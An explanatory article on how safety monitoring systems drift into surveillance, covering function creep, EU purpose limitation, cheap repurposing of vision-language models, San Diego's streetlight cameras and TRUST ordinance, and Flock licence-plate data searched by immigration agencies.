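# When AI safety monitoring becomes surveillance, and what keeps it to its purpose

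## How a safety monitoring system works and how its purpose can change

A safety monitoring system combines sensors with software that detects a hazard to people and alerts someone who can act on it. Examples include a camera in a lorry cab that detects the driver's eyes closing and a set of microphones that picks up gunshots across a neighbourhood. The operator is the employer, police force, city or other body that runs the system and receives its output. The vendor is the company that makes the system, and it can often change the software long after the sale. The monitored people are those the sensors record, such as drivers, workers or passers-by.

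The stated purpose of a safety monitoring system is the protective use its operators announce when they approve, buy or install it. But the sensors record much more than the hazard. A camera that can catch a driver falling asleep also films the driver eating, phoning or arriving late, and a manager or a detective may have a use for that footage. When a data system comes to be used beyond its stated purpose, often without a fresh decision, the change is usually called "function creep" or "mission creep". Driving licences are an old and fairly harmless example. They began as a road safety measure and gradually became identity documents, according to *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa*. The same article notes that creep often runs from care towards control, which is what people worry about when the use of a safety system changes.

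### From sensor to consequence

Suppose a haulage company fits its lorries with drowsiness cameras. An infrared camera on the dashboard films the driver's face, and software divides the video into short windows, perhaps a minute each. For each window, a model trained on many labelled recordings calculates a score between 0 and 1 from signs such as how long the eyelids stay shut. Someone has to choose a threshold, such as 0.8, above which the device raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more drowsy drivers but also causes more false alarms.

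In the simplest design, the alert then goes only to the driver. A buzzer sounds in the cab, the driver takes a break, and the device discards the images. EU rules require this kind of closed loop, in which the data stay inside the device, for the drowsiness cameras in new cars. Another design uses the same camera, model and threshold, but the device also uploads a ten-second clip to the vendor's server, which stores it with the time, the location and the driver's name and forwards it to a fleet manager. The manager may call the driver and suggest a rest, but may also put the clip in a personnel file and dismiss the driver after the third one.

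### Five choices that make up the objective

The lorry camera's purpose therefore needs a more precise description than "preventing accidents". A more useful description specifies five choices: what the system detects, whom it monitors, who receives the output, how long the output is kept, and what happens as a result. Changing any one of them can be enough to turn protection into surveillance.

| Choice | Lorry camera as a safety device | The same camera after one change |
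|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Long eyelid closure | Eating, phoning, talking |
| About whom | The person at the wheel | Passengers, or a driver off duty in the parked cab |
| Who receives the output | The driver | The fleet manager, an insurer, the police |
| How long anyone keeps it | A few seconds | Two years |
| What follows | A break | A warning letter or a prosecution |

Only the top row necessarily concerns the model's task. The other rows concern account permissions, storage settings and office policy, which an operator can often change in an afternoon. San Diego presented its streetlight cameras as a source of traffic and parking data, and detectives later used them in investigations. The main changes were in who received the output and what happened as a result.

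The retention period, meaning the time before the operator deletes recordings, matters because it determines how much material is available when somebody thinks of a new use for it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives the example of an organisation that automatically deletes its footage after two days and so has nothing to supply to a person who asks for it later. It would also have nothing to give a detective or a manager. According to the EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026), owners generally discover damage within a day or two, so keeping footage for a few days is often sufficient.

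### What function creep means

The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) observed with some surprise that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" before anyone wrote a paper about the concept. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do, and the argument depends mostly on the adjectives "transformative" and "contestable".

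Koops uses "imperceptibly" to mean that people fail to acknowledge the change as transformative, not that the change is secret. The haulage company begins by sending managers clips of drowsy drivers. It adds clips of phone use, since phones cause crashes too, then late departures, then the number of stops. Each addition looks like slightly more of the same, but together they turn a device for keeping drivers alive into one for managing their performance. In Koops's terms, the change looks linear but is not. It is "contestable" because a qualitative change calls for discussion, and none has taken place. The missing discussion also separates function creep from ordinary innovation. People who call a new use function creep are complaining that somebody introduced it without the discussion they owed to others, but the use itself is not necessarily wrong.

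Officials can also change a monitoring system's purpose openly. A city council may debate whether detectives can search traffic cameras, vote, and publish the rule. Residents may think the decision is bad, but they know it was made and whom to vote out. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body that preceded the European Data Protection Board, cites an early European rule on such changes, a 1974 Council of Europe resolution on public data banks. Under it, an authority could use stored data for a new purpose if a law explicitly permitted this, a competent authority granted an exception, or the rules of the data bank changed. When a detective phones an acquaintance in the traffic department and asks for a recording, none of these steps takes place.

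A monitoring system's purpose can change without anyone deciding to change it, and usually without bad intent. In *Video-Algorithmic Patient Monitoring in Mental Health Inpatient Settings*, a study of software that monitors psychiatric patients by video, some participants feared that passive overnight checks in some rooms would spread to day shifts, hallways and eventually every room. A hospital manager said of health systems generally that "these things just happen without people thinking about it properly".

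Even an openly adopted change can go partly unacknowledged, however. A public vote gives people a chance to contest the change, but the people voting may not recognise how large it is. Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) traces Swedish surveillance law, where the legislature openly adopted every expansion. An act of the early 1970s allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. Official committees in the late 1980s considered wider powers and rejected them as unacceptable in principle. In 2007 the legislature passed a wider law anyway, and the government defended it by citing the old act as a precedent.

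Naarttijärvi also describes "safeguard rollbacks", in which the purpose stays roughly the same but the protections around it weaken. When Sweden's signals intelligence agency gained access to internet cables in 2008, the police could not direct its searches, but they have been able to since 2013. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes a related change, in which systems keep their official role but shift towards one side of it, for instance from supporting people to controlling them. Checking only whether the stated purpose has changed will miss both kinds of change. Reviewing the five choices one at a time is a better way to catch them.

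Arif Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects to treating function creep as a deviation. Kornweitz argues that algorithmic systems are built for repurposing, so a new use is part of their normal operation, and that calling it creep suggests somebody controlled the functions in the first place. Kornweitz's main example is the UN World Food Programme, which collects biometric data from people who receive food aid. When it announced a partnership with the American data company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying intelligence to the United States. The Programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data, but the possibility of a new use still put people at risk.

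Kornweitz seems right that repurposing is normal, and the Syrian case shows that the harm can begin before any data move, but that is a poor reason to drop the concept of function creep. If new uses are to be expected, the stated purpose is most of what monitored people can hold an operator to, so it makes sense to settle in advance who may change it. The evidence is a separate weakness. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of writing on surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic, counted 30 authors who raised function or mission creep and found their discussions largely speculative. Records of what operators actually did with a particular system are better evidence than such warnings.

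### Why software makes change cheap

Older detection software was somewhat hard to repurpose. Its makers trained it on a fixed list of categories, and *Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models* (2025) notes that adding a category meant retraining. Someone had to collect and label images of the new target, retrain the model and test it. An operator who wanted a helmet detector to recognise union badges would have needed a budget and probably a contract with the vendor, and a colleague could have asked why at each stage.

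Models that link images with language remove most of that work. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, illustrated the difference in 2025 with the example of a zebra. An older system trained on millions of pictures of horses and elephants can recognise only those animals. A vision-language model may recognise a zebra without having been trained on a photograph of one, because it has learned from text that a zebra resembles a horse with stripes. Users type instructions in everyday words, which could be a request for a text message when the dog jumps on the couch or, in Stanley's example, "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". Stanley put the cost of analysing video with one of Google's models at roughly 10 cents an hour, or about $240 a day for a hundred cameras running day and night.

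Security services already work this way. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while new ones accept an almost unlimited range of questions. An officer can search for two men handing over a bag or a recently repainted vehicle. "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects," a European official told the newspaper.

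What a safety system detects, the top row of the table, has therefore become about as easy to change as the other four rows. The operator can change it by typing a different sentence, without changing the model. The change may leave no trace unless the system keeps an audit log, a record of who searched for what, when and for what stated reason.

The new sentence is also untested. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) measured how much the wording of a query affects what a detector finds. It tested four public detectors that accept free text, keeping the images and the target object fixed and varying only the phrase, for example "bicycle", "bike" and "bicycles". Accuracy here is average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding every instance with few false hits. On 800 photographs with 30 kinds of object, the detector least affected by wording lost about 5 points on average between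 the best and the worst phrase. The most affected fell from about 84 to about 60. In one photograph of a person at a food truck, a detector drew the same box for "human" and "person", but scored it 0.087 for "human" and 0.199 for "person". With the threshold at 0.10, only "person" produced a detection.

These were fairly small detectors, and the largest current models may well be more consistent. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) notes that text queries work poorly for look-alikes that are hard to tell apart in words, and for rare objects that have few captioned pictures to learn from. Rewording the query may not fix these problems. Either way, a vendor's accuracy figure for one query is weak evidence of how accurate the system will be on another.

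### Why a new use needs a new accuracy test

The old accuracy figures can become useless when the consequences of an alert change, even if the query stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the drowsiness detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it raises an alert in 95 of every 100 windows in which the driver is drowsy. Its specificity is 99%, meaning that it stays silent in 99 of every 100 windows in which the driver is not drowsy. The driver is drowsy in one window in 1,000.

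In 100,000 windows there are then 100 drowsy ones, of which the detector catches 95. There are also 99,900 alert ones, and 1% of those, or 999, set off a false alarm. That makes 1,094 alerts in total:

Share of alerts that are correct = 95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087, or about 9%.

Ten out of eleven alarms are false, even though both headline figures sound excellent. Windows in which the person is alert outnumber drowsy ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

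With one-minute windows, a driver on a ten-hour shift hears about six false alarms a day. Some drivers will start to ignore the buzzer, but this rate may still be tolerable because a false alarm is only briefly irritating, while failing to warn a driver can be fatal.

If the same alerts go into a disciplinary file, a driver who is never drowsy collects about 120 over 20 shifts, and a driver who is drowsy at the average rate collects about 131. A manager who ranked drivers by their alerts would mostly be ranking them by hours at the wheel, or by how often their faces or glasses confuse the camera. For nine in ten alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the detector could produce only about one false alarm in 9,500 alert windows, compared with one in 100 now. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more drowsy drivers, which works against its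 stated purpose.

The company could have someone review each clip before it counts against a driver. That might work, but the review would need its own test, because most of the clips would be false alarms and the reviewer would have to stay attentive. The original test compared alerts with real drowsiness but did not examine whether the driver was to blame. A driver may be exhausted because of the work schedule the employer set.

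### Purpose limitation

European law prohibits this kind of reuse under a rule called purpose limitation. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes and may not then process the data in a way incompatible with those purposes. The wording appeared in the EU's 1995 data protection directive and is almost unchanged in its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation. The Article 29 Working Party described the principle as a limit on mission creep.

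The purpose of a monitoring system has to be specific enough that people can tell when the system is being used for something else. According to the law firm Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Data Processing Through Video Devices*, the guidelines behind the EDPB leaflet do not accept "safety" or "for your safety" alone as a purpose for video surveillance. The leaflet rejects "property protection" as too vague and suggests "preventing theft in the warehouse" instead. It also warns operators against using security cameras for unexpected purposes, such as monitoring employees.

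The rule allows some new uses. To judge whether one is compatible, the Article 29 Working Party would look at how closely the new purpose relates to the old, what people could reasonably expect in the context, how sensitive the data are and how the new use affects people, and what safeguards the organisation has added. In one of its examples, an employer reuses data from alcohol checks. The possibility of disciplinary action, the sensitivity of the data, the employees' legal duty to provide them and the lack of any notice all count against the employer. The assessment is more favourable in a second example, where a vehicle registry passes owners' details to a manufacturer that must recall dangerous cars. The contract forbids marketing, and the owners benefit from the warning.

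It is less clear how much this principle restrains anyone in practice. The Working Party conceded that the wording is open-ended and that member states applied it differently. Kornweitz adds that police and intelligence agencies can often override the principle on national security grounds, which removes it when monitored people may need it most. Where no such law applies, limits have to come from elsewhere, perhaps a local ordinance, a union agreement or the vendor's own settings.

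Answering the same four questions shows how well a purpose is protected in any legal setting. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* proposes a similar but longer test for courts, covering the original legal basis, the authority for the new use, limits on access and retention, the effect on people's rights, and oversight.

- Who set the purpose, and did they write it down in terms that someone could breach?
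- Who could change it? The answer may be a legislature, or it may be anyone with an administrator's password.
- Who checked? An audit log that nobody reads is a different thing from an inspector with access to it.
- What did a breach cost? Somebody may have paid a fine or lost access to the data, or the operator may simply have carried on.

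## San Diego's streetlight cameras, 2016 to 2026

San Diego has run two networks of streetlight cameras in the past ten years and shut down both. The first had almost no rules about who could change its purpose, while the second operated under a detailed local surveillance law.

### The first network

In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and other sensors. The Sustainability Department pitched them as a way to tell residents about traffic patterns and available parking, and about 3,000 lights eventually carried the equipment. Police took well over a year to realise that the lights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune history reposted by PANA, an immigrant-support group opposed to the cameras. In 2018 detectives began using the footage to solve crimes, including a deadly shooting at a fried-chicken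 restaurant in the Otay Mesa district. The digital rights group EFF later called this "surprise" surveillance.

One of those recordings showed a sheriff's jail deputy fatally shooting a man who was running away. Prosecutors later used it to convict the deputy, who received a 12-year sentence in 2026. If the city had kept the images only for counting cars, prosecutors would not have had that evidence. A rule that limited police access, for example to named serious crimes with a judge's approval, could have preserved it.

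Residents wanted to know who had access to the cameras and whether the police were watching them. In January 2020 the Sustainability Department presented a policy on the use of streetlight data to a council committee, which unanimously rejected it, according to a later draft of the city's surveillance law, *An Ordinance Amending Chapter 5 of the San Diego Municipal Code*. By late summer the city had switched off the whole network.

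### What the TRUST ordinance requires

Opponents of the cameras formed a coalition during the dispute and pressed for a law to stop the same thing happening again. In August 2022 the council adopted the TRUST ("Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology") ordinance. *San Diego City Council Breaks TRUST* (Martinez, 2024) places it among the "Community Control Of Police Surveillance" ordinances, local laws that require public disclosure and a council vote for each police surveillance technology. These laws move the decision from the police department to elected politicians, ideally before anyone switches the equipment on.

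The procedure has five main steps, which City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) sets out in its amended form:

1. The department writes a surveillance impact report. It explains how the technology works, what it costs, how it may affect civil rights, how it has performed elsewhere and why the alternatives are inadequate.
2. The department also writes a surveillance use policy, which states the purpose, the permitted uses, who may see the data, the retention period and the penalties for violations. Staff must discuss the technology at a public meeting in every council district where they will use it.
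3. The Privacy Advisory Board, a body that advises the mayor and council, reviews both documents. It can recommend approval, ask for changes, object or take no position.
4. The council votes. It may approve the technology only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the proposed use safeguards civil rights, and no effective alternative would cost less in money and liberty. The use policy then becomes legally enforceable.
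5. By 1 February each year the department reports on how it used the technology, with whom it shared data, what its audits found and whether the technology achieved its purpose. The board advises on whether to continue, and the council can keep, change or withdraw its approval.

In practice, the police usually hold one central meeting and broadcast it to other sites, each with an officer to answer questions, according to a police lieutenant in Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026).

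The most useful clause against function creep requires a new council vote before staff use a technology "for a purpose, in a manner, or in a location not previously described" in the approved policy. Under that rule, the detectives in 2018 would have needed the council's permission to use a parking sensor as a source of evidence. The annual report must also list software updates and configuration changes that expand what a system can do. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board tells departments in *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) that it is no longer acceptable to leave such changes to a vendor without close monitoring.

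Under the ordinance, a missed deadline can help or hurt the department, depending on who misses it. If the board does not act within 90 days, the department can go to the council without the board's advice. But if the council has not authorised a technology already in use within four meetings of first considering it, the department must stop using it.

The ordinance's enforcement is weaker than its procedure. Anyone the city monitors in material violation of the rules can sue for actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000 or $100 a day, whichever is greater. But the claimant must first notify the city, which then has 30 days to fix the problem and can use the fix as a defence. A claimant who wins can recover at most $15,000 in legal fees. These sums probably matter less than the fact that drivers seldom learn that someone has searched for their cars.

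### The council overrules the board

The police soon asked for a second network, with 500 streetlight cameras from Ubicquia and automated licence plate readers (ALPRs) from Flock Safety. An ALPR is a camera whose software reads licence plates and stores them with the time and place. San Diego's ALPRs also recorded each vehicle's make, model, colour and distinguishing marks such as bumper stickers. The police kept the records for 30 days, or longer if an investigation needed them.

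This time the stated purpose was solving crime from the start, so the objection that police had taken over a parking project no longer applied. The disagreement was about the safeguards. In June 2023 the Privacy Advisory Board unanimously recommended that the council reject the use policies and impact reports for both the cameras and the plate readers. The board's *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024) lists its reasons, including a lack of transparency, missing information about the vendors and too little protection against unauthorised access.

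The mayor urged the council to approve the system anyway. In *From the Mayor's Desk*, Gloria (2023) cited a June 2022 grand jury report that found no valid privacy concerns in police use of the streetlights and recommended restoring them immediately. The council approved the system in August. In November the board objected that the contract did not prohibit the vendors from sharing data. That month the city signed a five-year agreement, and the City of San Diego's *Crime-Solving Cameras First to Receive Authorization Under Surveillance Ordinance* (2023) announced that the cameras and readers were the first technologies to complete the new process.

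The council was free to reject the board's advice, but several of the board's objections concerned missing information that the council needed to apply its own three-part test. One of the board's warnings also proved correct within months. Outside agencies ran nearly 13,000 unauthorised searches of San Diego's plate data between 29 December 2023 and 17 January 2024, according to Tihut Tamrat of the San Diego Voice & Viewpoint. The police found the access and closed it. Flock's wider network had made such searches possible. According to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025), the mayor attributed the searches to California agencies and a configuration error. But The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026) lists the Border Patrol and the immigration agency ICE among the searchers.

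### Deadlines, exemptions and emergencies

The ordinance covered far more than cameras, and it originally gave departments one year to put their existing technology through the review process. Near the end of that year, the board's chair said that none of some 300 technologies had completed a full review, StateScoop reported. The council extended the deadline to four years, ending in September 2026. To meet it, the city would have to review seven or eight technologies a month. Some residents thought the process wasted resources, since few people attended certain meetings.

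In early 2024 the council also voted six to two to narrow the law. The majority argued that the law required review of uncontroversial tools that affected only employees, such as key-card access to city buildings, according to Axios (2024). That complaint was reasonable, because reviewing such tools leaves the board less time for plate readers. But the amendments went further, exempting police databases and security cameras that protect city property. Martinez called them a "stunning reversal".

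Two of the exemptions matter particularly for function creep. One covers technology the city uses for internal investigations of its employees, such as vehicle trackers and police "early warning systems". The other covers software the police use to analyse data from already approved technology. A department could therefore buy a more powerful way to search existing footage without bringing the software to the board. The clause on new purposes might still require a vote, but somebody would first have to argue that the new search was a new manner of use.

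The ordinance also lets staff use unapproved technology in "exigent circumstances", meaning an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, or imminent danger of significant property damage. City staff decide in good faith whether such an emergency exists. They must then report it immediately to the council and the board, stop using the technology when the emergency ends, and destroy irrelevant data.

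In July 2024 the police used this clause to put streetlight cameras at 14 locations in Hillcrest before the annual Pride celebrations, and at nine locations downtown before Comic-Con, a large fan convention. An emergency procedure is an odd fit for events planned well in advance unless a specific threat appears at short notice, though the police may have had real reasons to fear an attack. La Prensa San Diego reported that three privacy advocates sued, arguing that the police had shown no imminent threat and had not disclosed the locations as the law required. The board held no meeting between May and 19 September, so it could not discuss the deployments in public until well after both events.

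### The police and the mayor's case

The police argued throughout that the system solved serious crimes. For the 2025 review, they credited the plate readers with helping in 600 investigations and leading to more than 420 arrests, according to Particle.news' *San Diego Panel Advances License-Plate Readers in Citywide Surveillance Reauthorization*. They also reported that the readers had helped solve four homicides and recover 20 or more guns, along with property worth $5.8 million from cases involving 440 stolen vehicles. By October 2026, Police Chief Scott Wahl put the total at more than 900 cases, including kidnappings and murders, according to PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026), another reposted Union-Tribune article.

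These numbers are evidence that the readers were of some use. Plate readers are well suited to finding stolen cars, and ABC 10 News reported that even some council members who opposed the system accepted that it worked. The figures are weaker evidence of how much the system added, because they count a case as a success if the data helped, whether or not detectives would have solved it with a witness or a shop's own camera. Under the ordinance, the council has to decide whether an effective alternative exists, and a count of assisted cases isn't enough to decide that. A comparison of clearance rates for similar crimes in places with and without readers would have been more useful.

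Gloria and Wahl also argued that the safeguards made San Diego different from other cities. Wahl said that other agencies could not access the department's data. Gloria described the city's privacy protections and public oversight as the strongest available. After a committee voted against the readers in October 2026, he accused opponents of "making life easier for criminals".

### Why the council changed its mind

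The council had many earlier chances to end the programme. In November 2025 San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board advised the council to stop using the plate readers until the police had corrected their annual report. The board's memorandum, *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), also stated that Flock and the police were not complying with the TRUST ordinance. On 9 December, after nearly six hours of comment and debate, the council voted five to three to renew the readers anyway. It also voted six to two to keep the streetlight cameras and unanimously approved 52 other police technologies, including SWAT robots and vehicle trackers.

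The readers also kept their funding in the June 2026 budget. Opposition then grew over immigration enforcement. Councilmember Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly supported the readers, withdrew his support in October, saying residents feared the cameras would help the federal crackdown. Councilmember Kent Lee, another former supporter, joined a unanimous committee vote to stop using the readers, citing residents' civil rights and the city's limited money. The four committee members and Whitburn made up five of the nine council members, enough to win a vote but one short of the six needed to override the mayor's veto.

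The sixth came after a news report on 12 November. *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (McWhinney, 2026), published by the news site Voice of San Diego, revealed that the police had used the readers in an internal investigation. An officer was accused of starting a sexual relationship with a woman he had met on a domestic violence call. In August 2025 internal affairs investigators had the plate data searched for his personal car and the woman's. According to the records, the search was made by the department itself, though some later coverage suggested that a lone officer had tracked a victim.

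The search did not place the two cars near each other. The evidence came later from the department's tracker on the officer's patrol car, which showed the car at the woman's home, according to The Dispute Index. Looking up a crime victim's movements, the most intrusive part of the inquiry, therefore contributed little.

The police said internal affairs had used the readers in six misconduct investigations, and that the use policy allowed this because it was not limited to criminal cases. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports this explanation and their assurance that they did not routinely monitor employees or the public. If they were right about the policy, the council had approved wording broad enough to cover staff discipline and a victim's private car, apparently without all its members realising it; otherwise, the public did not learn of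 a violation for 15 months, during which the council renewed the programme. Neither possibility reflects well on the review process. The 2024 exemption for internal investigations might help the department's case regarding the officer, but the victim did not work for the city.

Councilmembers Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert then withdrew their support, giving opponents a veto-proof majority. Campillo still considered plate readers a proven tool, but he said a system meant to protect the community had become "a means of inappropriate surveillance" and demanded an audit. The mayor promised not to veto a decision to end the programme, conceding that "safeguards alone are not enough" and that Flock and the city's use of its technology had lost public trust, according to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster KPBS reposted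 by PANA.

The internal affairs story was important, but the majority against the plate readers had already largely formed because of fear of immigration enforcement. On 16 November the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw authorisation for the readers. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reported that a second vote, to withdraw authorisation for the streetlight cameras, passed 5–2. Two members evidently saw a difference between a camera that films a street and a database that can be used to trace where a car has been.

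### The data and the hardware

By noon the next day, every San Diego police officer had lost access to the systems, apart from two administrators who were closing them down. Plate records that officers had already saved as evidence were kept. The city said it would delete everything that officers had not downloaded before the cut-off, and it began working with Flock to do so. On 20 November Flock confirmed that it had deactivated its services and disconnected them from the streetlights.

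The cameras themselves stayed on their poles for several more weeks. Flock did not own them, and the police said that Ubicquia would remove them at no cost to the city. A council member announced that removal would begin on 7 December, according to FlockAware's *San Diego begins removing Flock cameras* (2026), which relays a local television report. Ludy (2026) reports in *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* that the city will have removed them by 1 February 2027.

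Physically removing the equipment makes the decision harder to reverse. The first network was shut off in 2020, and less than three years later the council approved another. A future council could approve one again, but the city would also have to buy and install the equipment.

### Did the ordinance restrain the police?

The ordinance changed how San Diego introduced surveillance. Detectives began using the cameras in 2018, though the council had bought them for another purpose. In 2023 the police had to state their purpose, publish a policy and ask for a vote. The written policy also gave opponents a standard for judging later conduct, such as the internal affairs searches. In Koops's terms, people in the city could contest the change before it happened, and many did.

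However, the ordinance looks weak as a limit on day-to-day use. The council approved the system against the board's unanimous advice, then renewed it a month after the board declared that the police and Flock were breaking the law. The police could invoke an emergency before a scheduled festival. The ban on unapproved access did not prevent thousands of outside searches. In its guide for departments, the board recommends software that blocks any search without a traceable incident number, and auditors who are independent of the staff they inspect. These controls apply at the time of the search, when a council vote is months away. But the board published the guide in March 2026, more than two years after the city signed the contract.

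The ordinance was more effective at producing public arguments. Each annual review brought a police report, a response from the board and a hearing at which hundreds of residents could speak. Opponents could point to a written finding of non-compliance instead of relying on general fears about surveillance. But the most damaging story came from a journalist using internal affairs records, not from the official process, and Campillo's reaction suggests that at least one council member voted in 2025 without knowing about the searches.

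The annual vote probably mattered more than any of the paperwork. The contract was due to run until late 2028, and without a scheduled review, council members who had changed their minds would have had to find a way to reopen it. With one, Council President Joe LaCava only had to move an item from December to November. The city could also act without the ordinance, as it did when it switched off its first network in 2020. The formal safeguards did not lead to a faster shutdown. The first network lasted about two years after detectives began using it, and the second closed about three years after its contract, though the two periods differ too much for a fair comparison, especially because the federal immigration crackdown made the later cameras more threatening to many residents.

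A council vote also depends on how much attention a technology attracts. Plate readers were controversial nationally, and a coalition of some 30 local groups opposed them. The same night the council ended the camera programme, it renewed authorisation for dozens of other police technologies.

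## Flock Safety's licence plate network and immigration searches

San Diego's council could make rules for its own plate readers, but people at agencies elsewhere also searched the data. Flock Safety, the vendor, connects thousands of local camera systems into a network that police anywhere in the country can search. If a town buys ten cameras to find stolen cars, whether they are used only for that depends partly on police departments the town has never dealt with.

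Flock started in 2017 and now leads the American market with more than 100,000 cameras, according to Seets's *What We Know* (2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies have contracts with the company, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026).

### How the network works

As in San Diego, the cameras log each passing car's plate and appearance, including details such as a roof rack or a broken window. Flock stores the records in a central database and, until August 2026, kept them for 30 days by default.

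The system checks the plate of each passing car against a watchlist of wanted vehicles, or "hotlist", and alerts the police department if it finds a match. Officers can search past records by plate or description to see where a car has been. The software can also list vehicles that visited a certain place or often appear near one another, according to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), the most detailed study of the network's sharing in one state.

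Each customer's cameras form a separate "network", and an administrator decides who else may search it. The administrator can allow nobody, named agencies, agencies within a set radius or the same state, or police nationwide. Ticking one box turns on nationwide access. Shops and neighbourhood associations also buy cameras, and many share their data with the police, though Flock says these private customers cannot search police data. The police in Yakima, Washington, could access cameras at 92 Lowe's hardware stores, including some in other states.

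An officer must enter a reason before searching. Flock's audit log stores it with the officer's identity, the time, the plate and the number of networks and cameras searched. Customers can download two monthly reports, one on their own officers' searches and one on outsiders' searches of their cameras. Neither includes the results, and the first gives the number of networks searched but not their names. In Renton, Washington, the list of organisations sharing data with the police had 91 entries, yet the department's searches reached as many as 6,511 networks.

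### What towns bought and what police searched for

Flock presents its cameras as a way to collect evidence for solving crimes. Unraveled Press' *Eyes on the heartland* reports that state grants to fight retail crime paid for a large new set of cameras in Illinois. In Ridgeland, Mississippi, the police chief at the time told the press that the cameras helped with cases from "theft to crimes of violence".

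Ridgeland's officers later logged searches about residency, job applicants and noise. EFF found these entries in an analysis of millions of logged searches, which it published in May 2026. Officers at 26 agencies had used the network for noise complaints, some of them searching more than 6,500 networks. The school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches, over half of their total, between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. The district defended the searches by saying that its schools were highly sought after and that residency fraud was a continuing problem. Even if that is true, searching for a family's car across thousands of networks can also reveal where the family sees a doctor or worships.

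An earlier EFF analysis covered more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving "protest" as the only reason. EFF also found that over 80 agencies used derogatory or stereotyping terms for Romani people in their searches, many without mentioning a suspected crime, as Techdirt reported.

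But a log entry can make a search look worse than it was. Some of the protest searches concerned threats against the protesters. When EFF asked the police in Davidson, North Carolina, about a search labelled "Employment Background", the chief called the label a poor choice of words. The officer was investigating a possible breach of a protective order that a background check had turned up.

### How immigration agencies reached local data

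Two federal agencies do most US immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people inside the country, while Customs and Border Protection (CBP) includes the Border Patrol. Washington State is a good test of whether local limits still work inside a national network, because its Keep Washington Working law bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement.

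In July 2025 the University of Washington researchers sent public records requests to 48 agencies that used Flock, asking for both kinds of audit report and for the sharing settings. They reviewed records from 31 or 35 agencies (their report gives both numbers). The report's appendix lists 22 agencies' audit reports on outside searches, and the Border Patrol had searched the Flock data of 17 of those agencies.

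At least eight departments, including the Yakima police and the Benton County sheriff's office, shared their data directly with the Border Patrol by listing it as a permitted agency at some point in 2025. Even this was hard to establish. For example, one Yakima report dated 19 May 2025 lists the Border Patrol as a recipient, but a less detailed report from the same day omits it.

The Border Patrol also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it. Dozens of its users ran thousands of searches between 9 May and 24 August 2025. Their stated reasons included "immigration", "narcotics trafficking" and "money laundering", so not every search concerned deportation. Many reasons, such as "targeting", were too vague to show what the search was for.

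Flock's federal pilot programme may explain this access. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied that the company had federal contracts. In August 2025 Flock admitted to a Denver television station that it was running a pilot with CBP, and it later acknowledged another with Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency that had by then moved most of its staff to deportation work. Flock said CBP had asked local departments to share their data and many had agreed. The news site 404 Media concluded that CBP could search almost the whole national network. The departments may also have ticked the national box without realising what it did, but the records the researchers obtained do not show whether this happened.

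After the pilot closed, local officers could still search the network on ICE's behalf. In May 2025 reporters revealed that officers were running national searches for ICE (Stanley, 2025, *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*). On 23 May a user at the Yakima County sheriff's office ran two searches across 89 networks, giving "ICE" as the reason. The searches appeared in the logs of at least ten other Washington agencies. The University of Washington researchers considered this almost certainly a violation of state law. According to EFF, some local agencies had also lent their logins to federal immigration officers.

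In many other states, police can legally help with immigration enforcement. Giaritelli (2026) reports in *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* that more than 2,300 police departments assist ICE, and that their help can include sharing Flock data. Some have signed 287(g) agreements, named after a section of immigration law, under which local officers carry out certain immigration duties. A Washington town that shares its data nationwide also shares it with these departments. Searches with reasons such as "immigration" or "criminal alien" appeared in the logs of 19 of the 22 Washington agencies.

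The three agencies without such searches were the police in Olympia and Mount Vernon and the sheriff's office in Kittitas County. The researchers attributed this to their sharing data only within the state, but that explanation seems doubtful. Their table lists out-of-state organisations for Kittitas, which also supplied only one month of logs. Renton and Prosser listed no out-of-state organisations, yet the Border Patrol searched both agencies' data.

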